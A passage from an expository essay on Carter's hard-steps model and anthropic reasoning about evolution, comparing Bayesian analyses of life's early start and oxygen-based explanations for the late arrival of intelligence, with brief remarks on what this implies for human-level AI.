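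Shulman and Bostrom express that judgement as a broad starting distribution, with only a small part of the probability on intrinsic times between one and ten billion years. The size of that part depends on the distribution's range. If every power of ten up to 10^20 years is equally likely at the start, then, given when we appeared, long intrinsic times have about 95% of the probability. If the distribution stops at 10^11 years, they have about 65%. Whitmire's comparison of radioactive half-lives with Earth's year supports Carter's assumption, but half-lives range over many powers of ten, and nobody knows whether evolutionary times vary as widely. Brewer and colleagues call our position near the end of the window weak evidence that life seldom develops into intelligence, and the small factor of 1.6 supports that description.

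Someone who accepts SIA would still reject very long intrinsic times, whatever the date.

### Several steps in one window

Carter thought human evolution depended on innovations that might have to wait for suitable conditions, rather than on one lucky event. He estimated that strong selection steadily directed towards our present state could have produced it tens of thousands of times faster than evolution did. But selection favours whatever is useful at the moment, and changing conditions push species in one direction and then another. Eyes are useful almost anywhere, so they don't have to wait long to evolve. Wings evolved in only a few lineages, because the beginnings of a wing are usually a burden. Carter knew of no organism that had ever evolved freely turning wheels.

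Steps with short waits will happen on any planet that stays habitable long enough, so Carter ignored them. He counted only hard steps, which are essential for a civilisation and have an expected waiting time much longer than the planet stays habitable. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

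Let a step have a constant chance λ per year of happening once it becomes possible. The chance that it has happened within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance that all of them are complete by time t is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × t^n / n!

The formula divides by n! because n random times fall in the required order with probability 1/n!. With five steps, doubling the time available makes success 32 times as likely.

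Observers see only the successes. To find when a successful planet finishes, divide the chance of finishing by time t by the chance of finishing within the whole window T:

P(finished by t, given success within T) = (t/T)^n.

The rates cancel, so the date of intelligence depends on how many hard steps there were and not on how hard each one was. The dates of the steps are distributed like n pins dropped at random on a line of length T and read from left to right. The pins divide the line into n + 1 pieces, and no piece tends to be longer than another, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1). The last step therefore comes at nT/(n + 1) on average, which leaves T/(n + 1) before the window closes. With one hard step, intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the window, so half the window remains on average. With five hard steps, an average of one sixth of the window remains.

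Shulman asks what we should have thought if intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of the window. Such an early arrival would be likely if intelligence were very easy to evolve. Among planets where intelligence evolves within the window, it would happen on one in a hundred if evolution required one hard step, and on one in ten billion if it required five hard steps.

Because the rates cancel, we can use the timing to limit the number of hard steps but not to estimate how rare intelligence is. Five steps that each take ten windows on average will all succeed within one window on about one planet in twelve million. A single step that takes 10^1000 windows on average is enough for Hard Intelligence, and the few planets that completed it would have the same spread of completion dates as planets with a single, much easier hard step. Carter made a similar point in 1983, arguing that if there are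 ten steps and the intrinsic time is at least a hundred times the window, we are probably alone in the visible universe. With only one step, an intrinsic time 10^10 times the window would make us unique in the Galaxy.

### Hanson's locks

The economist Robin Hanson uses a lock-picking example in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) to explain why a step with an expected wait of a trillion years should look no longer than one with an expected wait of twenty billion. Someone has to open five locks one after another by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have from one to five dials of ten digits each, and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. With unlimited time, the hardest lock would usually stand out because it would take days.

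Suppose each person has only one hour to open all five locks, and we count only those who succeed. The LessWrong entry *Great Filter* quotes Hanson's average times for these rare successes. The first two locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours. The fourth and fifth, which usually average ten and 100 hours, take 0.24 hours each, and 0.24 hours are left at the end. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that usually averages a million years would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

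If many people each have an hour to open a very hard lock, those who succeed are about equally likely to do so in any minute. If the lock were a thousand times harder, about a thousandth as many people would succeed, but their opening times would be spread over the hour in the same way. Likewise, the fact that a transition in the history of life took a billion years does not show that it normally takes that long. We can infer that a step was easy if it took much less time than the others, provided we know when the attempts began.

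### How many steps fit

Hanson's leftover time is useful because we can estimate it for Earth without identifying the steps. If 4.5 billion years have passed, L billion remain, and there are n improbable steps, the share of successful planets on which intelligence evolves at least as early as it did on Earth is (4.5/(4.5 + L))^n. The table gives this share for three values of L, the last of which is close to what Carter assumed in 1983.

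| Hard steps (n) | 1.1 billion years left | 1.8 billion years left | 5.5 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% | 45% |
| 2 | 65% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% | 9% |
| 4 | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| 7 | 22% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 11% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.1% | about 1 in 9 million |

If human-level intelligence took three hard steps, we arrived earlier than expected, given that Earth has 5.5 billion years left. Ten steps are hardly credible. Carter concluded that there had been one or two, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as candidates. This surprised him. He had expected many hard steps, because advances such as the placenta seem to follow one another every hundred million years or so in the fossil record.

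Carter saw two possible explanations. An unforeseen change in the climate might have been due to end the window long before the Sun died, or most of the apparent advances might have been unnecessary. He thought the first explanation ad hoc and preferred the second, since he saw no obvious reason why a civilisation could not have arisen among egg-laying animals. But later climate research supported a shorter window. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, and by 2007 Carter accepted an estimate that this would leave only about another billion years.

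With 1.1 billion years left, seven hard steps would put us among the earliest 21% of planets where intelligence evolves, according to a figure from Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. Being that early would be only slightly surprising, so the time left sets only a soft limit on n, the number of hard steps.

For a quick estimate of n, the number of steps, suppose the time left is exactly average for that number. Then n equals the time used divided by the time left. The table compares this ratio with published counts. Watson's 2008 paper, *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, gives a best guess of four steps, probably the emergence of bacteria, complex cells, specialised cells and intelligent life with language. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, a post on Hanson's blog, uses a later study that estimated a longer future for life on Earth.

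| Source | Time left (billion years) | 4.5 divided by time left | Hard steps proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1983 | about 5 | 0.9 | 1 or 2 |
| Hanson, 1998 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4 to 7 |
| Carter, 2007 | about 1 | 4.5 | 4 to 8, best fit 5 or 6 |
| Watson, 2008 | about 1 | 4.5 | fewer than 10, best guess 4 |
| *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* | 1.75 to 3.25 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1 or 2 |

Disagreement about the number of hard steps comes mostly from forecasts of Earth's climate and very little from biology. Carter said in 2007 that he would return to an estimate of two steps if life on Earth turned out to have at least two billion years left. The time left is still uncertain. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If 1.8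 billion years remain and intelligence requires seven hard steps, only 9% of the planets where it evolves would have produced it as early as Earth did. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) also notes that a longer future suggests proportionally fewer steps.

To compare values of n, we need to ask how likely each one makes an arrival at about 4.5 billion years, because the shares in the first table are not probabilities that a given n is correct. With 1.1 billion years left, five steps make that date about twice as likely as one step does, ten steps make it 1.4 times as likely, and twenty make it about a third as likely. The date is therefore only weak evidence for choosing between one step and ten. But a hundred steps make it tens of millions of times less likely than one step does. From this, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck cannot have sped up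 our evolution at hundreds or thousands of separate points, or uniformly over the last few billion years. Hard Intelligence remains possible if the luck was concentrated in a few places.

The dates of the steps offer another test, since hard steps should be spread roughly evenly through the past. Mills and colleagues find that the five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The intervals between them average 0.84 billion years, which is close to many estimates of the time left. In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson considers this match a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps.

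The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Hanson and Watson had made even spacing a criterion for hard steps, so that criterion could influence which candidates people proposed. In 2007, for example, Carter assigned two steps to each of the two long geological eons and one to each of the short ones because that made the intervals more equal. The intervals are also more regular than the model predicts. With five hard steps, they should typically vary by about 85% of their average length, but those between the popular candidates vary by only 25 to 50%.

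### The last six million years

Where the hard steps occurred in the sequence matters for AI, because a hard step between apes and humans might well correspond to something engineers still have to discover.

Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was completed just now, 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. Each of the other four is equally likely to have occurred at any time in those 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them occurred in the last 6 million years, after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is about 4 × 6/4,500, or half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since that separation. Shulman's slides extend this inference to all of primate history, which began 55 to 85 million years ago. Over that period, the chance of a second hard step rises to between 5 and 7%.

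A stronger argument holds that the change from ape to human did not include even one hard step. A hard step should take about as long as the time Earth has left, which is many hundreds of millions of years, but this change took only a few million years.

Whether this works depends on when the wait began. In the model, a step's duration runs from when the step becomes possible to when it happens. The split from chimpanzees marks when our ancestors parted from our closest surviving relatives, which need not be when human intelligence became possible. If Neanderthals were still alive, the corresponding date would be much more recent, and if chimpanzees had died out, it would be older, but the wait for human intelligence would be the same.

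If any animal with a reasonably complex nervous system could have taken the step, it had been possible in many lineages for about 600 million years, since large multicellular animals appeared. In the example with five steps, the last wait is that short or shorter 44% of the time, so the timing doesn't suggest that the step was easy. One lineage eventually took it, and naturally that lineage had close relatives that had not. If only primates could have taken the step, the probability of a wait as short as the one observed is 5 to 7%. If only hominids could have taken it, the probability is between 1 and 2%, using Shulman's date of 14 to 18 million years ago for their origin. If the step became possible only after the separation from chimpanzees, the probability is 0.5%, and the stronger argument succeeds.

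The result is much the same if an easy development or a slow change in the environment, rather than another hard step, made it possible for apes to become intelligent. Such apes would then have existed for 6 million years, with about 1.1 billion years left. A hard step would be equally likely to happen at any time in that period, so it would fall in the first 6 million years about half a percent of the time.

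Whether the step to human-level intelligence was hard depends on which animals could have taken it. If it required a rare combination of hands, social life and brain structure that only apes had, the step itself was probably easy, and any improbable part was the evolution of such apes. If octopuses, crows or dolphins could also have taken it, they went a long time without doing so, as we would expect if the step were hard. We cannot tell which is true from the date at which humans appeared.

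The change from ape to human could also have included a hard step even though most of it was quick. Perhaps one improbable change occurred early in our lineage and the rest followed easily. Observers should expect to appear fairly soon after the last hard step, since only easy ones remain. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) identifies symbolic language and the genetic code as bottlenecks, and a change like symbolic language might have allowed the rest to follow easily.

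Hanson's 1998 work suggested at least one hard step since hominids evolved, but his later *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, which gives Earth a longer future, allows none in the last half billion years. A long future does not by itself exclude a recent last step, because a single hard step is as likely to fall in the present as at any other time in the window. Excluding one also requires the assumption that our ancestors spent the last half billion years on developments that took time but did not require luck.

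Shulman draws two lessons for AI. First, if we are confident that some early steps were hard, such as the origin of life or of multicellular bodies, few hard steps are left for the period shortly before humans, which matters most for designing AI. Second, one remaining hard step just before humans could mean that AI as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee would give little warning of human-level AI. Even if there was at most one recent hard step, we can't infer how hard it was from the timing, which is the same whether the step succeeds on one planet in a hundred or one in 10^1000.

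### Dead ends, lost steps and delays

The model assumes that evolution can keep trying each step until it succeeds. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, another post on Hanson's blog, calls such steps "try-try" and contrasts them with "try-once" steps. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical example of a try-once step, in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets but only a few early designs can eventually support human-level intelligence. Whichever design appears first fills the available niches and keeps the others out. Nearly all planets then end up with a design that can't lead to human-level intelligence, however much time they have left.

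Such a dead end does not affect the timing. If only one planet in a million gets the right design, the others produce no observers, and the planets that do have the same history as if the right design had been guaranteed. The limits on n apply only to steps that require waiting, so even twenty such dead ends would be compatible with when humans appeared. Shulman's slides mention this possibility for our ancestors, whose nervous systems might have been unusually easy to extend without any visible sign of it at the time.

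The model also assumes that a completed step stays completed. But an asteroid impact or other catastrophe might wipe out every organism that carries an innovation, and evolution would have to start again from an earlier stage. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall) extends Carter's model to include such losses, as well as dead ends.

Their title sounds paradoxical, but the effect also comes from looking only at successes. Suppose a catastrophe would undo a step once every 100 million years on average until the next step makes it secure. If the next step is hard, the planets that get through are mostly those where it followed quickly. On those planets, the interval between the two steps averages 100 million years, however long the habitable window is. Several hard steps could then occur in a short period, and someone who used Carter's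 formula would count too few. Shulman and Bostrom accept this, but think the objection is much weaker at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer period also gives evolution more chances to complete the steps.

The loss of steps matters most for the last six million years. An innovation found in all complex cells is hard to eradicate, but one found only in a small population of apes disappears if that population dies out. If such populations typically lasted only a million years or two, two hard steps in quick succession would be more common among successful planets than the half a percent calculated above. The limit of one recent hard step is therefore better supported for widespread innovations than for those found only in our ancestors.

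Built-in delays have the opposite effect and reduce the estimated number of hard steps. Large animals need oxygen, and photosynthetic microbes may have needed hundreds of millions of years to build up enough of it. That time wasn't spent waiting for a lucky event, so it must be subtracted from the window. If delays account for 2.5 of the 4.5 billion years so far, that leaves 2 billion years of waiting in the past and 1.1 billion in the future. Seven hard steps would then put us among the earliest 5% of successful planets instead of the earliest 22%. Hanson makes the same correction in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, saying that if there was only one hard step, Carter's model applies to the window minus the time taken by delays and by steps that only enable others.

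In 2007, Carter considered an extreme case in which a lack of oxygen made Earth unsuitable for our kind of evolution until about a billion years ago. The usable window would then be only about two billion years long, and the estimate would fall back to one or two hard steps. He preferred to think that the rise in oxygen was itself a hard step or the direct result of one, in which case the full window still counts and there were probably five or six hard steps. Mills and colleagues propose that environmental delays can explain our late arrival without any hard steps.

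## What the early start of life shows

Life appeared early in Earth's habitable window, although intelligence appeared late. Earth had oceans 4.4 billion years ago, and Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, takes the earliest fossils to be 3.7-billion-year-old stromatolites (layered mounds built by microbes) from Greenland. Life therefore took at most 700 million years to begin, in a window of more than five billion. Since probable events tend to happen sooner than improbable ones, this seems to show that abiogenesis is easy.

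The inference is biased because observers need time to evolve after life begins. Suppose evolution always takes 3.7 billion years to get from the first life to beings who can date rocks, and Earth can support such beings for another 0.9 billion years. Life then had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago for them to evolve here in time. Any observer on Earth would find that life began between 4.4 and 2.8 billion years ago, and 3.7 billion years ago is near the middle of that range.

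The bias is stronger if there were several hard steps. Suppose the origin of life was the first of five such steps, and the last was completed after 4.4 billion years. The other four then fall at random within that time, and there is about a 50% chance that the earliest falls in the first 700 million years. So on about half of the planets where observers took as long to evolve as they did on Earth, life would have begun as early as the Greenland fossils show, even if it almost never began elsewhere.

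Whitmire, who thinks our existence is evidence for easy abiogenesis, gives the early date no weight for this reason. But it deserves some weight, because life could have begun somewhat later and still have led to us. The early date is weaker evidence than it looks, and several authors have tried to calculate how much weaker.

### A lottery with a uniform prior

Lineweaver and Davis (2002) examine whether life's quick start on Earth means that it is common elsewhere. They compare Earth to a gambler who buys a lottery ticket every day and belongs to a group who have all won within twelve days. The gambler won within the first three days. This is some evidence that winning is easy, even though the group contains no losers, because in a hard lottery the winners' first wins would be spread evenly over the twelve days.

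For Earth, a "day" is 600 million years, their upper limit on how long abiogenesis took. They base it on carbon isotopes that suggest life existed more than 3.85 billion years ago. The unknown q is the chance that life begins on an Earth-like planet within one such period. In the version behind their main result, Earth is a random pick from the planets where life began within two periods, and the share of those where it began in the first is

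q / (1 − (1 − q)²) = 1/(2 − q).

Their prior, the probabilities they assign before looking at the data, makes every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely. They conclude with 95% confidence that life begins on more than 13% of Earth-like planets within about a billion years.

Most of that confidence comes from the prior. The expression 1/(2 − q) rises only from 1/2 to 1 as q goes from 0 to 1, so the data favour a certain start over a nearly impossible one by two to one. The uniform prior alone implies 95% confidence that the figure is above 9.75%, and the early start of life raises that bound to 13%.

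Lineweaver and Davis argue that the selection effect favours planets where life began a few billion years before observers evolved, rather than planets where it began quickly. If abiogenesis had taken a billion years longer, we would have evolved a billion years later. But this argument requires Earth to still be habitable then, and a billion-year delay would use up roughly all the habitable time Earth has left. Lineweaver and Davis concede that life may have had to begin within one or two billion years.

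In a *Comment* on their paper, Flambaum uses the same dates to argue instead that life's early start gives hardly any information about other planets. If human evolution took many crucial steps, the first should have come early. Flambaum compares the time abiogenesis took with the time life has existed, and estimates about ten steps between the simplest life and humans.

### Why slow rates survive the data

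Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced the 13% result to its prior. Let λ be the rate of abiogenesis per billion years, so that the average wait is 1/λ. If life began a billion years after Earth became habitable, and the present is at b billion years, the likelihood is

λe^(−λa) / (1 − e^(−λb)).

The numerator is the probability density for life to begin at time a. The denominator is the probability that it has begun by now, as it must have for us to exist. The table uses a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, and compares each rate with the limit in which abiogenesis almost never happens.

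| Average wait for life | λ per billion years | Likelihood | Relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 10 | 0.067 | 0.3 |
| 500 million years | 2 | 0.736 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion years | 1 | 0.613 | 2.8 |
| 10 billion years | 0.1 | 0.262 | 1.2 |
| 100 billion years | 0.01 | 0.226 | 1.02 |
| Without limit | approaches 0 | 0.222 | 1 |

When λ is tiny, the numerator is close to λ and the denominator to λb, so the likelihood approaches 1/b, or 0.222. The peak is only 3.3 times as high, so the early start favors an average wait of 500 million years over one of 10^1000 years by only that factor. Brewer's own dates, a = 0.25 and b = 4.3, give a factor of about 6.

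Anyone who initially thinks a very slow rate is ten times as likely as the best-fitting one will still favour it by three to one. Brewer prefers a log-uniform prior, which treats every power of ten as equally likely, because nobody knows even roughly how large λ is. But the likelihood never falls towards zero at slow rates, so the answer depends on the slowest rate the prior allows. Without a limit, the calculation gives no probabilities. The uniform prior on q hides this difficulty because it gives almost no weight to chances as small as one in a million. It makes a value between 0 and 0.02 only as likely as one between 0.49 and 0.51.

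If the prior covers rates from 10^−11 to 10^3 per billion years, the probability that the average wait exceeds ten billion years is 71% both before and after accounting for the dates in the table. The two figures match partly because the formula lowers the probability of very fast rates as well as slow ones. It assumes that life began exactly at time a, whereas fossils show only that life had begun by then.

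Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, correct for this. They also require a minimum time for observers to evolve after life begins. Let Δ₁ be the longest time abiogenesis can have taken on Earth, and Δ₂ the longest it could have taken while still leaving time for us to be here now. Their likelihood is

(1 − e^(−λΔ₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔ₂)).

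Let Δ₁ be the time between Earth becoming habitable and the earliest evidence of life, and Δ₂ the time between Earth becoming habitable and the latest date at which life could have begun and still produced observers by now. Given that life began within Δ₂, the probability that it began within Δ₁ approaches 1 if life tends to arise quickly and Δ₁/Δ₂ if it tends to arise slowly. The early start of life can therefore favour a fast origin over a slow one by a factor of at most about Δ₂/Δ₁. On optimistic dates, with Δ₁ at 200 million years and Δ₂ at 3 billion, that factor is 15. On conservative dates, with 800 and 900 million years, it is 1.1, which is almost no evidence for a fast origin. A factor of 300 would require life to have begun within 10 million years of Earth becoming habitable, and Spiegel and Turner know of no direct evidence that it did.

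Spiegel and Turner tried three priors for λ. If all values of λ are equally likely, abiogenesis is almost certainly fast, and if all average waiting times are equally likely, it is almost certainly slow. The data hardly change either conclusion, but they make a larger difference under a log-uniform prior. With rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years and the optimistic dates, the probability that λ is below 1 per billion years falls from 50% to about 12%. It would fall less if the prior allowed slower rates. The lowest rate they consider, 10^−22 per billion years, corresponds roughly to life beginning once in the observable universe.

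Finding a second, independent origin of life on Mars, on a planet around another star, or even on Earth would be much better evidence than life's early start. Our existence requires only that life began once, so the selection effect would not weaken this evidence.

### Kipping's odds for life and intelligence

Spiegel and Turner had to choose how long observers take to evolve once life has begun, and used values between 1 and 3.1 billion years. Kipping's *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) instead estimates this time together with the rate of abiogenesis. In its model, life begins at one constant rate, intelligence then follows at another, and both must happen within T = 5.3 billion years.

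Kipping compares fast and slow abiogenesis on the assumption that intelligence is slow to evolve, since this gives a fast origin of life the least support. Let t be the delay before the first evidence of life. If life begins almost at once, intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the window, and the probability that it arrives within a particular interval of length t is t/T. If life is slow to begin as well, every pair of waiting times that fits into the window is equally likely. Plotted against each other, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2, and those that match Earth's dates fill a square of area t², so the probability is 2t²/T². Dividing one probability by the other gives the minimum odds in favour of a fast origin:

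(t/T) / (2t²/T²) = T/(2t).

If abiogenesis did not have to leave time for intelligence to evolve, the odds would be T/t. The selection effect in this model therefore halves the evidence but does not cancel it. A slightly longer formula applies when t is large.

The minimum odds are 2.8 to 1 based on microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago, and 8.7 to 1 based on disputed carbon traces in 4.1-billion-year-old zircon crystals. These figures compare two extreme hypotheses and don't depend on a prior for the rates. Converting them to a probability still requires judging how plausible each extreme was before considering this evidence.

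For intelligence, Kipping does need a prior for the rates. Let f be the fraction of replays of Earth's history in which an event happens within the window. The prior on f is proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)), which favours values near 0 and 1. Kipping chose this prior over a log-uniform one, which requires an arbitrary lower limit. With this prior, extremely slow evolution of intelligence fits the data about 1.5 times as well as the average over all rates, which Kipping reports as 3:2 odds that intelligence would rarely evolve again. Very fast evolution does not fit at all, since intelligence took four billion years.

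The 3:2 figure gives no reason to doubt Hard Intelligence, because Kipping's prior all but rules out extreme rarity before the dates are considered. The prior gives a probability of only 0.06% to values of f below one in a million, and about 10^−500 to values as low as Hard Intelligence implies. The dates count slightly in favour of extreme rarity.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall, 2021) covers more than these two events. Gazeau (2026), in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, describes the work as extending the hard-steps framework to the major evolutionary transitions. According to Brewer and colleagues, the paper also argues that our arrival near the end of the window suggests that intelligence evolves at a low rate, but they consider this weak evidence.

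Including more evolutionary transitions gives more dates to explain, but the timing of a hard step does not depend on how hard it is, so a claim about how rare intelligence is still has to rest on the prior. The conclusion also depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* suggests that if this period is longer, intelligence may be less difficult to evolve than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued.

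### A common ancestor 4.2 billion years ago

Kipping returned to the origin of life in 2025 because of a new date for the last universal common ancestor, the most recent organism from which all present life descends. Moody and colleagues (2024) estimated when it lived by comparing genes that had duplicated before its time, and calibrated the result with fossils and isotope records. They arrived at 4.2 billion years ago. Life must be at least that old, so t is at most 4.404 − 4.2 = 0.204 billion years, and the minimum odds are

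5.304 / (2 × 0.204) = 13 to 1.

This is the first result above 10 to 1, the usual threshold for calling evidence strong. Kipping finds that the odds stay above 11 to 1 however long Earth remains habitable. They would still be 10 to 1 if an unknown civilisation had arisen 535 million years ago, which would mean that intelligence took less time to emerge. If life began on Mars and then reached Earth, the odds could fall to 9 to 1.

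Kipping cautions that the date estimate is recent and may not survive further scrutiny. He adds that conditions like those on the early Earth may be very rare, in which case life could be rare even though it begins quickly wherever they exist. Across Moody and colleagues' 95% interval for the date, 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, the minimum odds range from about 8 to 1 to 36 to 1.

The odds are also a minimum only within Kipping's model, which has a single step from life to intelligence. If intelligence required four hard steps after the origin of life, life would have to start early to leave time for them, even if it usually takes a long time to start. An early date would then be less surprising. The last column of the table makes the same comparison for that case.

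| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Odds for a fast origin, one later step | Odds for a fast origin, four later hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Stromatolites | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |

Even with the new date, four later steps bring the odds well below the threshold for strong evidence. This matters because the short time Earth has left is the reason for suspecting several hard steps, and that reason does not depend on how life began.

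Lineweaver and Davis also mention that life might be able to begin only under the conditions of a young planet. Large impacts, for example, might have supplied the chemical and thermal imbalances it needed. Life would then have begun early or not at all. If those conditions lasted 500 million years, a start within the first 204 million is unsurprising, and the odds in Kipping's model with one later step drop to little more than 2 to 1. Kipping varies the lifetime of the whole biosphere, but this doesn't test the possibility, because the period suitable for abiogenesis could have ended long before the period suitable for animals.

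Taken at face value, odds of 13 to 1 would raise an undecided person's confidence that abiogenesis is fast from 50% to 93%. Someone who began at 100 to 1 against a fast origin, perhaps because of the chemistry involved, would still be at about 8 to 1 against it.

### How the competing likelihoods fit together

Brewer's likelihood stops at the present, while Kipping's runs to the end of the habitable window. Brewer and colleagues show that both can be correct. They use Full Indexical Conditioning and simplify Kipping's model by leaving out the separate step to intelligence. For N habitable planets, they obtain a likelihood proportional to

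(1 − e^(−NλT)) × [(1 − e^(−λb)) / (1 − e^(−λT))] × [λe^(−λa) / (1 − e^(−λb))].

The last factor is Brewer's likelihood from 2008 and accounts for the date life began. The middle factor accounts for the present date, since life that is slow to begin will more often begin after that date. Multiplying these two factors gives the simplified version of Kipping's likelihood. The first factor is the probability that life begins on at least one of the N planets. It matters only when λ is so small that life would probably not begin anywhere.

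The disagreement was therefore about which facts to treat as new data and which to include in the prior. The choice affects how strong the evidence appears. If T is 10 billion years, the middle factor raises the advantage of the best rate over very slow ones from 3.3 to 7.4. That is still too little to exclude a slow origin, and Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic estimates of how common life is.

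Their derivation assumes that every planet with life produces the same number of observers, whenever life began there, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. Planets where life begins late should have fewer observers or none, and the assumption leaves out this selection effect, which makes the early date hard to interpret. The expression reconciles the two likelihoods, but it needs another term for the time evolution takes, and that term would weaken the case for a fast origin.

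### Later steps after an easy origin

If further evidence confirmed that life begins quickly on planets like Earth, the origin of life would no longer be a candidate hard step. The later candidates, such as complex cells and human-level intelligence, would be as uncertain as before. Lineweaver and Davis accept this and regard their result as compatible with Carter's view that intelligence is rare even if life is common.

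An easy origin of life would barely reduce the estimated number of hard steps, because that estimate comes from the time Earth has left. With 1.1 billion years remaining, the quick estimate was 4.1 steps, and subtracting 200 million years for a fast origin of life lowers it only to 3.9. If Carter's model is right, there could still have been about four hard steps, all after life began.

An easy origin of life would also slightly weaken Shulman's argument that hard early steps leave few hard steps for the period shortly before humans, which is the period that matters most for AI. The argument would then have to rely on other early steps, such as the evolution of multicellular bodies.

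## Late intelligence without improbable steps

Life may have begun easily, but intelligence took about another four billion years. Carter attributed the delay to improbable steps. In a 2025 reassessment in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues argue instead that complex cells, animals and humans could not have lived on Earth for most of its history, mainly because the air held too little oxygen. On their account, each appeared after the planet became habitable for it, and none needed extraordinary luck.

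### How oxygen could have set the pace

Earth's air held almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history. Photosynthetic bacteria produced oxygen, and between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago it became a permanent part of the atmosphere, most likely at a few percent of today's level. It settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history so far.

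Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. Open-air fires need about 88%, so industry based on combustion also could not have developed until oxygen reached roughly that level. The table lists the conditions that Mills and colleagues discuss for the five most popular hard-step candidates.

| Candidate step | Condition | Condition met (billion years ago) | Step completed by (billion years ago) |
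|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilising impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Perhaps cooler seas, or more land and fresh water | Unknown | 2.2 |
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4% of today's oxygen | 2.2 or earlier | 1.6 or 1.0 |
| Animal multicellularity | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% of today's oxygen | Disputed | 0.54 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 53 to 59% of today's oxygen | 0.4 | 0.0003 |

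The case is clearest for humans, who could not have lived on Earth a billion years ago. It is weaker for complex cells. Earth had enough oxygen for them by 2.2 billion years ago, but the oldest fossils that look like complex cells are about 1.6 billion years old, and the oldest that clearly belong to the group alive today are about a billion years old. Complex cells may have appeared before the oldest known fossils of them, so the gap may be shorter. If it isn't, a lack of oxygen doesn't explain why they took more than half a billion years longer to appear.

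By some estimates, the air had enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, and by others only shortly before. In one experiment, clusters of yeast cells grew much larger without oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but stayed small at 27%, so a little oxygen might have held back large bodies. But the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails that could drive water through a colony. Yeast lacks these tails, so the result may not apply to animals.

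Oxygen levels can't explain when photosynthesis appeared, because photosynthesis produced the oxygen. Mills and colleagues point to chemical evidence that the early seas were hotter than 70 °C, which is about the upper limit for photosynthetic bacteria. Many climate models give 0 to 40 °C. If those models are right, something else must have caused any delay.

### Why a step may look unique

Few biologists think the evolution of eyes was improbable, because eyes evolved perhaps forty times. Each of the five candidate improbable steps seems to have happened only once, and many biologists take that as a sign that the step was unlikely. Mills and colleagues reply that a probable event can also leave only one line of descendants.

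An evolutionary step can look as if it happened only once because the other lineages that took it died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago and began turning it into part of its own cell. The ancestors of plants had done the same thing more than 900 million years earlier. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would now recognise it as a second case of this step.

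The first lineage can also occupy the available niche and keep out later ones. Bacteria evolved at least two systems for living on light, based on different pigments. According to modelling that Mills and colleagues cite, one system makes better use of scarce light and the other of scarce protein, so neither can drive out the other, but together they leave no room for a third. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose, which Mills and colleagues call "pulling up the ladder".

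They apply these explanations to each candidate:

- **The origin of life.** By one estimate, life could have begun at least ten times with only one line surviving. Established life might also have outcompeted any newcomers, and the oxygen it later released ended the chemical conditions in which life had begun.
- **Oxygen-producing photosynthesis.** The first bacteria to manage it may have spread before any others could perfect the chemistry.
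- **Complex cells.** These arose when one simple cell took up residence in another. There may have been several such partnerships, and some puzzling early fossils might come from those that left no descendants.
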